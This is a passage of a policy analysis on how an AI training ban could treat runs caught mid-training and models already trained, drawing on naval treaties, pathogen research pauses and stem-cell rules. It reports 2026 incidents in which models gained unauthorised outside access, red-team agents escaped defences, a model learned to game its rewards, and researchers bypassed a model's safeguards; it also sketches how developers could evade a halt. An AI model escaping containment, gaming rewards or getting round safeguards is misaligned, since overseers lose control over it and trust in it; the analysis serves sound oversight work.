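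The test was whether an experiment could reasonably be expected to make one of these viruses more harmful or easier to transmit through the air between mammals. Applying it required predicting the result, so inspecting the laboratory couldn't settle the question. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, had to review its grants and decide which projects might meet the test, and it identified about twenty. A single grant often paid for both permitted and paused experiments, so a researcher might have to stop only some of them.

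An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The NIH allowed several projects to resume in December 2014, about two months after the announcement. Some were on MERS, for which researchers needed infected animals to test treatments. Over the whole pause, the NIH let roughly half of the projects continue. One team at the University of North Carolina had begun building a hybrid coronavirus before the pause, and the NIH let the work continue after reviewing it.

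The remaining projects waited more than three years, until the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review on 19 December 2017. Two prominent influenza laboratories waited longer, and news that they had permission to resume came out only in February 2019. The pause was meant to last for one round of expert discussion, but for some researchers it lasted longer than a typical postdoctoral job, while those who got an early exemption lost a couple of months.

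### Half-built data centres

The data-centre moratorium bill discussed earlier, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, has not become law. Under the House text from June, the construction or upgrading of "new or existing" AI data centres "may not commence or proceed" from the day of enactment. The section's heading refers only to new data centres, but the word "proceed" plainly covers a site where work has begun. This resolves a doubt about half-built sites left by a March 2026 summary of the bill, *Section by Section*, which refers to "new" projects.

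The bill has no exception for half-built sites and no earlier cutoff date. Its drafters evidently knew of such sites, because the findings compare the size of a Meta data centre under construction in Louisiana to Manhattan. The bill also doesn't specify what a builder may do to leave a site safe, such as finishing a roof before winter.

The definition of a data centre includes all the buildings, equipment and server racks on connected sites under common ownership, if the owner uses them to develop or run AI models at scale. Large facilities with high-powered racks or liquid cooling also qualify. If one hall is in service and a second is half-built next to it, the company must stop work on the second, whether that work counts as new construction or as an upgrade of the first. It could keep using the finished hall.

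However, "upgrading" is undefined, and server racks are part of the data centre. Run A's developer could continue training in a finished hall, but it might break the law by adding chips to speed up the run. Replacing failed chips with newer ones could raise the same question. The Washington Treaty, which froze naval bases in parts of the Pacific, handled a similar problem better by expressly allowing the customary repair and replacement of worn-out equipment.

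To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws covering AI safety, jobs, electricity prices and several other matters. Until then, the Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, demand documents and make future permits conditional on compliance. These powers suit a moratorium on construction, since a construction site is about as easy to inspect as a shipyard.

### How far a training run resembles a half-built ship

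Under earlier bans, governments could usually see how far work had progressed, because shipyards, silos and factories stand in fixed places and take years to finish. The worst disputes arose where a roof or an ambiguous design hid what was going on. Training runs always take place indoors, and an inspector can measure their progress only with the developer's records or access to the hardware.

Like capital ships, frontier runs are few and expensive. By the earlier estimate, one to five would be in progress at any time, so a law could list exempt runs by name, as the Washington Treaty listed ships. If it exempted only some of them, legislators should expect the owners of the others to ask for something in return, as the United States and Britain did when Japan kept *Mutsu*. An inspector would also learn less from a run's name than from a ship's, because Run A's developer could triple its planned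 computation without changing the name, and *Mutsu* could not have grown that way.

Ships also took long enough to build that diplomats could negotiate over them during construction. Hughes made his proposal on 12 November 1921, and the three powers announced their compromise 33 days later, on 15 December. Run A needs only 35 more days of pretraining. If its developer could continue training during a similar negotiation, the run would be nearly finished before anyone decided whether to exempt it.

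Stopping a training run for a few weeks does comparatively little harm. An unfinished hull rusts and occupies a shipyard, and an interrupted animal experiment may have to begin again. A checkpoint does not deteriorate, and the developer can use the chips for something else during the pause. The developer mainly loses time, which matters a great deal if competitors keep training but much less if they have to stop too. The sunk cost that made naval powers reluctant to scrap their ships is therefore a weaker argument against a short pause than against a permanent ban.

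The comparison is least reassuring for scrapping. A navy that broke up a battleship needed years of new construction to replace it, and foreign observers could see that it was gone. But a developer can delete Run A's checkpoint in front of an inspector and still have a copy elsewhere. A frozen virus sample is a closer comparison, because a laboratory can store it cheaply and grow more later. But the sample needs a freezer and people who know how to handle it, while a copied checkpoint fits on a few hard drives.

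Conversion might save part of the investment in a run, as it did with *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. A general-purpose checkpoint could become a narrower model, for example, or pass to a joint project. The carriers show the risk of allowing a narrower model, because the naval powers spared the hulls for a use that seemed less threatening but proved more so. Narrowing a model is also much easier to reverse than converting a battlecruiser into a carrier, if someone has kept the original checkpoint.

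The owners' position also differs. In 1922 governments gave up ships they had ordered themselves, and their rivals made matching sacrifices. A licensing ban would force private developers to stop their runs. Unlicensed competitors of Run A's developer would have to stop too, but if a joint project held the only licence, that project would be the most important competitor and would keep training.

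## What to do with a run caught in mid-training

On the day a licensing ban takes effect, Run A has used 1.8 × 10²⁶ of its planned 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and needs about 35 more days on its 100,000 chips. That chip count is realistic for a frontier run, since OpenAI used more than 100,000 for its largest run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The law could require the developer to delete the model, seal it under joint custody, finish it within a fixed limit, wait for an evaluation, or hand the run and its staff to the joint project.

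The effect of each option depends on how useful the checkpoint is when training stops. Unlike a battleship that was 60% complete, which could not fight, Run A's checkpoint could become a working model with a few more days of training.

### Why a half-trained checkpoint is not a half-good model

A developer does most of pretraining at a high learning rate, so each batch of data moves the weights a long way. The model learns quickly, but its weights keep overshooting the best values nearby. Towards the end, the developer lowers the rate almost to zero. Each batch then moves the weights less, so they settle and the model's prediction error drops sharply. Engineers call this stage the cooldown, annealing or learning-rate decay.

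A checkpoint from the middle of a run has not had its cooldown, so it performs worse than a model whose developer planned to stop there. In *EvoLM* (2025), checkpoints saved 20 billion and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run did worse on general tests and mathematics than models fully trained on the same number of tokens.

The developer can repair much of this afterwards. Under the older cosine schedule, the learning rate falls gradually along a curve whose length the developer fixes in advance. The developer can instead hold the rate constant and lower it only at the end, in a cooldown. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) explains that a cooldown can start retrospectively from any checkpoint. In its experiments on small models, the benefit of a longer cooldown levelled off at about 20% of all training steps. On a long run, a cooldown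 of 5% nearly matched the cosine result. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) also reports a steep improvement during the last 20% of training, in a model with 210 million weights.

If Run A's developer made the cooldown 5% of a shortened run, it would take 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or less than three days on the cluster. A 20% cooldown would take 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 13 days. Either would produce a finished base model, trained with about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total with the shorter cooldown or 2.25 × 10²⁶ with the longer one.

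Larger projects vary a good deal in how long they anneal. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens and kept only 1.3% of them for a final annealing stage. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 62.5 to 67.1. But the learning rate had already fallen along a cosine curve, and the team had switched to better data, so 1.3% may be too little for a run stopped at a high rate. The main decay of the German-English model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) took about 5 trillion tokens. In *IMU-1* (2026), a 20% cooldown of a small model matched the cosine schedule, while a 10% cooldown did worse than none at all. This odd result suggests that these comparisons are noisy. Three days to two weeks is a reasonable estimate for Run A, but nobody has published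 a test at its scale.

The missing 40% of the budget also matters less than it sounds. Early studies of scaling found that a tenfold increase in computation cuts prediction error by roughly 11%. At that rate, the full run would end with an error only about 2% lower than the version finished at 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although small differences in error can still mean noticeable differences in ability.

### If the laboratory keeps the weights

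A law that stops Run A but leaves its checkpoint with the developer therefore works only if it also prevents a very small amount of further training. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips, a twentieth of the original, could complete the 5% cooldown in 55 days.

The developer can get part of a cooldown's benefit without further training by averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* reports that averaging considerably improved models trained at a constant learning rate, though less than a cooldown did. *WSM* (2025) proposes merging checkpoints instead of decaying the learning rate. For a model with a trillion weights, averaging ten checkpoints takes about 10¹³ operations, far too few to trigger any compute threshold.

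The developer might even skip the cooldown and go straight to post-training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that models pretrained without decay do better after fine-tuning on example answers, and its experiments include models with 1 billion weights.

Making a usable model also leaves the checkpoint intact. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) split off a branch from a run at a constant learning rate, lowered the rate only on the branch, and let the main run continue. Test scores rose quickly once the rate began to fall. Run A's developer could likewise finish one copy in secret and still present the original to inspectors with a matching hash.

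A halt order should state whether cooldowns, checkpoint averaging and post-training count as forbidden training. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would probably cover all three, since it forbids modifying a covered system. MIRI's limits would forbid the cooldown, which uses far more than 10²³ FLOP, but a FLOP limit cannot stop averaging, which takes very little compute.

### Halt and delete

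Before a deletion, inspectors need a list of every checkpoint and where each copy is stored, including backups and copies at cloud companies. They also need to know about any model that the developer merged with Run A or distilled from it. The developer stops the run, the inspectors match the files to the hashes lodged earlier, and the developer erases the files while the inspectors watch. If the developer encrypted its checkpoints from the start, destroying the keys makes even a forgotten backup useless.

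Run A's developer loses 52 days of work on the cluster, worth about $250 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. If a court later strikes down the ban, the developer has to start over.

Deleting a partly trained model fails if even one copy survives. Inspectors can use a hash to identify a file, but not to show that no other copy exists, and destroying the encryption keys doesn't help if an employee has already saved an unencrypted copy. Inspectors would have to rely on access records, interviews and whistleblowers. Deletion also gives the developer a strong reason to cheat, because a developer that complies gets nothing back.

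### Seal the checkpoint under joint custody

Joint custody starts the same way, but the developer saves one last complete checkpoint along with the training code. An inspector resumes the run from this file for a few steps to confirm that it works. The custodians then encrypt the file and divide the key among, say, the developer, the government and an international body. They store the file at two sites, and the developer erases its other copies, including the recent checkpoints it could average.

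While the seal is in place, nobody can finish the model or use it. If the authority later lets the run continue, the developer will have lost time but no work, and will still need the same 35 days to finish.

If all three keyholders must agree to open the file, any one of them can block the run forever, and losing one key makes the file permanently unreadable. If two are enough, the developer and its own government can open the file over the international body's objection. They are also the pair most likely to want to, especially if they suspect a foreign competitor is cheating.

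Custody has the same weakness as deletion, since the developer may have kept a copy. But an honest developer can hope to resume training, and the law can take that chance away from a company that hides a copy. The larger risk for the developer is a seal with no end date. Frontier models become outdated quickly, so Run A's checkpoint might be worth almost nothing after two years in custody.

### Finish up to a fixed cap

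Under a cap, Run A may continue up to a total amount of compute that the law fixed in advance. The cap suggested earlier, the smaller of the declared plan and twice the compute used by the cutoff date, would allow Run A its full 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer declares its remaining compute, inspectors record how many chips are running, and training stops when the total reaches the cap.

Inspectors can roughly check compliance with the cap by counting days. The cluster needs 35 days at full speed to reach the cap, so a run cannot exceed it sooner, and any training after that needs an explanation, such as earlier hardware failures.

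The result is a finished frontier model, the largest gain in capability of any option. Legislators could instead set a lower cap that allows only a cooldown. A cap of 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would give Run A's developer a usable model in three days and waste none of the completed work.

A compute cap fails when the developer gets a more capable model from the same number of operations. The developer could switch to better data for the cooldown, as Lidin and colleagues did when they added instructions, code and mathematics. It could also use reinforcement learning after the cap ends pretraining, unless the cap covers reinforcement learning too.

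Legislators could instead limit measured performance. *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (Exame, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories agree on a common capability ceiling until they can monitor their models better. One of his measures is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The article notes that laboratories use different data and that later training can add ability without changing the perplexity measured after pretraining.

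The developer of a half-trained run could also keep the learning rate high until the model passes the perplexity test, then improve it with a cooldown. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a fall of 8%. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a cooldown consistently lowered the comparable error by 2.45%, though in models that generate text by a different method. If Run A's cooldown had a similar effect, the developer could gain nearly a third of the GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 improvement within days of passing the test. An inspector should therefore cool down a copy of the model before measuring it.

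### Evaluate first, then decide

Case-by-case permission halts a run while evaluators test it. The authority needs a team of evaluators, a standard for dangerous capabilities and a deadline. Run A's developer stops at a checkpoint and gives the evaluators a copy. They train it briefly with a falling learning rate and add some post-training, because otherwise they would underestimate its capabilities. They then test whether it can, for example, help design a weapon or break into computer systems. The authority may let the run finish, add conditions such as better security and another test when the run is 80% complete, or place the checkpoint in custody.

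Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed parts of such a system for normal times. He wants companies to assess risks before each new training run, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would also block training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

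This option could let a harmless run finish and stop a dangerous one, which a fixed rule cannot do. But the authority has to decide about the fully trained model based on tests of a model that is only 60% trained. The evaluators also have to build a working version of a model that the ban might forbid, so the test copy needs the same protection as the original.

A slow decision can do as much damage as a refusal. Run A has only 35 days of pretraining left, and the American review of paused virus experiments took more than three years for some projects. If approval becomes automatic after a deadline, an understaffed office will approve runs it never examined. A better default would be to keep the run sealed and pay the developer for each week past the deadline.

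### Transfer the run to the joint project

The joint project could take over Run A and finish it under its own licence. It would need the complete checkpoint, the training data and code, the logs, and the right to use all of them. It would preferably also use the same cluster, because the software for a large run is closely tailored to its hardware. Project engineers would repeat a few training steps to check that the run behaves as before. The developer's staff could then keep working on it under the project's management and security rules.

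The work and most of the added capability survive, but the project controls them. That may reduce the danger if the project is more secure and less hurried than the company was. It would not satisfy anyone who thinks such a model is unsafe whoever controls it, which is MIRI's objection to an early joint project.

The transfer fails if the project lacks staff, a data centre or procedures on the effective date, as it likely will if it takes as long to build as Belfield expects. Governments can seize files but can hardly force engineers to work for a new employer. A project that received three half-trained models from three companies would also struggle to combine them because their designs would differ, so it would probably finish one and shelve the others.

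The size of the payment determines whether companies gain from having started early. If the project reimburses only verified computing costs, Run A's developer gets about $250 million and makes no profit. If it pays what a protected model would be worth, companies can expect to gain almost as much as they would from an exemption.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026 after their models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also suspended the use of frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused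 reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Restarting took longer than stopping. OpenAI restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then examined each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, but a significant number of workloads for its Astra model were still paused on 18 August. The company reported "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitored.

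According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. If the hold began with the shutdown on 20 July, it lasted 39 days, slightly longer than Run A needs to finish. It is unclear whether OpenAI's run had begun before the hold, because the company called it "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" the run. Regulators would need to know which was true to apply a grandfathering law.

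OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training then resumed with internet access blocked. The company expects to need more pauses as the technology develops, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

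Anthropic paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or a better monitor, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February the company had discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint, changed the environments and resumed training.

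These cases are good evidence that developers can interrupt large-scale reinforcement learning for days or weeks and resume without starting over. They also support approving work in stages, since both companies restarted some of it well before the rest. And the pauses were useful, at least by OpenAI's account of the flaws it found.

They are much weaker evidence about a legal halt to pretraining. Neither company has described stopping a pretraining run partway. Anthropic did postpone pretraining its next model from November to January, but a company loses less by starting late than by stopping a cluster that is already running. Reinforcement learning was also the obvious thing to pause, because the models were using tools and executing code, whereas in pretraining a model mostly learns to predict stored text.

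The companies also chose when to stop and decided when they had done enough to resume. They kept their weights, chips and staff, and could expect to sell what they had trained. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company's summer pause did not cover all research, training or customer products. According to UA.News, smaller-scale research also continued during Anthropic's delay and will recover part of the lost time. Companies that accepted these interruptions might still fight an order to stop everything and surrender a checkpoint to a competitor.

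Outsiders could verify very little. The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The blog Tech Trenches similarly complains in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner still welcomed OpenAI's August pause, which was voluntary, like the others that year. She argued that laboratories should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to.

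### Comparing the options for Run A

| Option | Added capability | Wasted work | Ease of checking | Reward for having started early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt and delete | None, unless a copy survives | All 52 days | Hard; nobody can prove that no copy exists | None |
| Joint custody | None while sealed | None if the run resumes soon; nearly all if it never does | The halt is fairly easy to check, hidden copies are not | Small; a head start if the ban ends |
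| Finish up to a cap | A model of up to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.9 × 10²⁶ with only a short cooldown | None | Moderate, from chip and electricity records | Large |
| Evaluate first | From none to the full model | Some delay, or everything after a refusal | Hard; the authority must judge a model that does not exist yet | Depends on the chance of approval |
| Transfer to the joint project | Up to the full model, under the project's control | Little if the project is ready | Moderate; the handover is visible, hidden copies are not | None if payment covers costs; large if it covers market value |

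A cap is the easiest option to enforce without new institutions, but it gives the largest reward to a company that started its run just before the cutoff. Setting the cutoff earlier could reduce that reward. Joint custody is the easiest option to reverse, because the authority can still choose any of the others later.

### Whether to let the run finish

Supporters of letting the run finish can argue that a halt prevents little, because most of Run A's training is already in the checkpoint and the developer is days away from a usable model. A developer allowed to finish openly has less reason to hide a copy, and inspectors can study the result. Delay can also weaken a developer's competitive position. WPXI reports that Amodei called even his own six-week postponement substantial, because the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese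 models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

The checkpoint's value is also a reason to guard it more closely. Finishing pretraining gives the developer a stronger base for reinforcement learning, which might add far more than the last 2% reduction in error. The concern about lost leads applies mainly to foreign competitors outside the ban, since domestic ones would have to stop too. Governments can also address the wasted work more cheaply than by granting an exemption. They could reimburse Run A's $250 million of computation, far less than the $8 billion that a protected model was worth in the earlier example.

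The case for halting a run is that the authority can reverse a mistaken halt more easily than a mistaken decision to let the run finish. If it seals the saved checkpoint of a run that turns out to be safe, it can release the file a month later and the developer can resume training from the same step. Once a dangerous run has finished, the company may already have copied the model, distilled it or used it to help design the next one.

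Critics can reply that a reversible halt may never be reversed, because temporary restrictions tend to outlast their purpose. A fixed deadline with compensation for delay answers part of this objection, but it does not help a company whose foreign competitors keep training.

For a run like this, sealing the file first and deciding afterwards seems better if the custodians and evaluators are ready on the effective date. If they are not, the seal is little more than the developer's promise to leave the file alone, and a low cap that inspectors can check against chip records might restrain the developer more.

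## What to do with models already trained, and for how long

A finished model can earn money or do harm without any further training. A law that stops every run therefore still has to settle what owners may do with the models they hold. It can treat seven activities separately:

- storing the weights, which preserves the investment in case the ban ends
- using the model internally, which outsiders can hardly see and which at an AI company includes research on better models
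- serving existing customers, some of whom have built products on the model
- serving new customers
- training the model further
- using it to build other models, for example to write training code or generate training text
- publishing the weights.

Existing customers bought a lawful product and may need months to replace it. New customers can choose something else, so turning them away costs the owner revenue but doesn't disrupt any existing use. Training the model further or using it to help build other models goes against the purpose of the ban, because it produces new capability. A law could therefore sensibly let owners store their models and serve existing customers, but forbid most other activities. Under such a law, Company C in the earlier example, which had used its model only internally, could keep the model but not run it.

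These activities are hard to keep separate. Customers can distil a model they have access to, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes Anthropic's frequent warnings that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have done so. Allowing a developer to serve a model therefore gives customers a way to build other models, even if that isn't the law's purpose. Internal use raises a similar problem, because an engineer who asks the model to speed up the code for a small lawful run can later use that code for a large one.

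### Why publication is different

A company that sells access to a model runs it on its own machines or a cloud provider's, and can switch it off. Once the company publishes the weights, no government can list all the machines that hold copies.

The American company Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. If Moonshot took the weights down, Cursor and everyone else who had downloaded them would still have their copies. A government could ban large cloud companies from hosting the model, which would end much of its commercial use, but it could not stop people from running copies on private servers.

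A sunset can therefore work fully only for models whose owners have kept the weights private. A company that publishes the weights the day before the ban puts its model beyond most later limits, so legislators who want a sunset need to make a ban on publication take effect no later than the cutoff date.

### How far an old model can still improve

Cursor's work also shows how much training a company can add to an existing model. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes further pretraining on a data mix that emphasised code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), a Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. If so, Cursor added about three times the original amount, which is nine times what the European Commission's abandoned one-third test would have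 allowed.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal programming test, against 44.2 for its predecessor and 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. Without a score for the unmodified Kimi model, these figures don't show how much of the ability came from Cursor's training. But Cursor later used the same published weights again for Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

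Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or mostly makes existing ability reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved 23.5% of them with a single random attempt, but all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In another of the paper's experiments, though, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30% to about 41%.

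The 64 attempts matter for a ban because they need no training. An owner who is allowed to run a model but not change it can still generate many answers and keep the best, if the owner can tell which is best. This is practical for mathematics and software, where a program can check the answer, but much less practical for advice or strategy.

The amount of training is also a poor guide to its effect. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on artificial tasks that combined several simple steps. Some could perform every step reliably but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to strengthen. After modest training in combining the steps, reinforcement learning brought large gains. If frontier models behave similarly, a small permitted adjustment could prepare an old model for a much larger jump in capability.

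Owners can also improve the software around a model, often called a harness, which calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and gives it tools. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score without retraining once its harness retained earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations.

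ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, found a similar effect in GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Part of the gap may reflect a handicap in the standard harness, and this is only one test. Still, a regulator that had measured Astra with the standard harness on the effective date would have badly underestimated it.

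It is uncertain how much of this an owner could achieve by training instead. Gai and Block (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, trained small models on records of a harness at work, and the harness still did significantly better than the trained models. They also proved, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that repeated calls with a memory can solve problems that a single pass through a model of fixed depth cannot. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers the hypothesis that post-training has begun to replace much of what elaborate harnesses used to add. The old model improves with either method, and a law that limits only training would restrict only some of the improvement.

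### Limiting further training

Given these gains, the law needs a limit on further training, and the simplest limit is zero. The owner registers a hash of the finished weights, inspectors hash the weights on randomly chosen serving machines, and any difference is a violation. If the law allows a little training, as MIRI's draft does, legal training will also change the hash, so inspectors must work out how much computation caused the difference.

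Even with a limit of zero, the owner could train a second copy elsewhere. Suppose the owner of a protected model serves customers from a cluster like Run A's and secretly diverts 5% of it to training. At the same speed per chip, the diverted share would pass MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 14 hours and reach 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, about a fifth of Run A's full plan. Customer demand varies by more than 5% from day to day, so inspectors could not detect the diversion from electricity bills. They would need a whistleblower or records from the chips themselves.

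Freezing a model's weights also makes the model harder to repair. But an owner can often fix a safety problem outside the model, for instance with a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, and the law could permit small filters of this kind.

Harnesses are harder to regulate than weights because almost any program that calls a model counts as a harness, and customers write their own. Limiting the chips used to serve the model would restrain some uses, but Astra's better harness needed fewer resources. Repeated testing with the best available harness seems more useful, since it measures what the protected model can do now.

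### Three days on the market

In June 2026 the US government restricted a released model with no transition period. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence.

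On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports two versions of what followed. An official said the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

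The Commerce Department required a licence to export either model, and it counted access by foreign nationals as an export even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, although the department had not ordered it to shut anything down. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

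Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for these controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm considers it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person.

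The weakest point was probably the claim that using a model remotely is an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and a bill pending in Congress would have given it the power to control such access. The Harvard Law Review notes that a user never sees the model's weights or code, so it is doubtful that the company has released any technology to the user. The government could answer that distillation extracts the technology anyway.

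The order quickly hurt some users. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its Canadian developers could no longer work. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. Firms also had to search their own systems for automatic connections to Fable, since a product could depend on it even if no employee ever logged in, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

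*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed over 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about bypasses, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard.

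Whether the suspension made anyone safer is disputed. Anthropic says weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The episode affected other companies. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request and received permission for a broad release in July. The think tank, a critic of the administration, objects less to the power to restrict a model than to the government using that power secretly, without rules or judicial review.

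The episode is good evidence that an owner that controls a model's weights can withdraw it within hours. It is weaker evidence about how much withdrawing models under a licensing ban would disrupt users. Fable had been public for three days, few customers had had time to rely on it, and they could return to an older model. A model that businesses had used for two years would be much harder to remove overnight.

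It also shows that drafters should divide permissions along lines the company can check. A rule about nationality cut off everybody, not just the people it was aimed at. A company can easily use its account records to tell existing customers from new ones. Its engineers need continued access whether or not customers keep theirs, because they have to find and repair the fault.

### Stem-cell lines that existed on paper

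A much older American rule protected work begun before a cutoff, with no sunset. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on human embryonic stem cells only for lines that scientists had begun deriving before his speech at 9 p.m. that evening. A line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, so researchers can share it almost like a file. Bush wanted to avoid funding the destruction of more embryos. Scientists could still create new lines with private money.

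Because the cutoff coincided with the announcement, nobody could rush to qualify after the speech. But the government had counted stem cell lines that scientists had barely begun. Bush spoke of more than 60, and the National Institutes of Health later listed 78 eligible derivations. Only about 21 of those ever became available to researchers. Some never grew into stable lines, and others belonged to laboratories that withdrew or could not supply them.

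*And Then There Were Two* (Scott, McCormick and Owen-Smith, 2009) found that in practice American researchers relied heavily on two stem cell lines, both from Wisconsin. The protected lines had also grown in contact with mouse cells, which made them less suitable for treating patients. Scientists pressed for access to newer lines. Congress passed bills in 2006 and 2007 to allow it, but Bush vetoed both. President Obama ended the restriction in 2009.

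A permanent exemption for old lines did not satisfy the researchers who used them, because the lines fell behind what scientists could make elsewhere. Users of a protected AI model may similarly demand a later cutoff date rather than a longer exemption for the old model. The supply problem would probably not recur, however, because a finished model works immediately and every copy is identical. If a law protects 30 models, all 30 can stay in use.

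### Power plants that outlived their exemption

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission standards for new power plants but left existing ones mostly to the states. An old plant came under the federal standards for new ones only if its owner modified it, which the Act defines as making a physical or operational change that increases emissions. Amendments in 1977 added a permit requirement for new and modified plants. Congress set no deadline for old plants to meet the new standards, and many people expected the plants to wear out.

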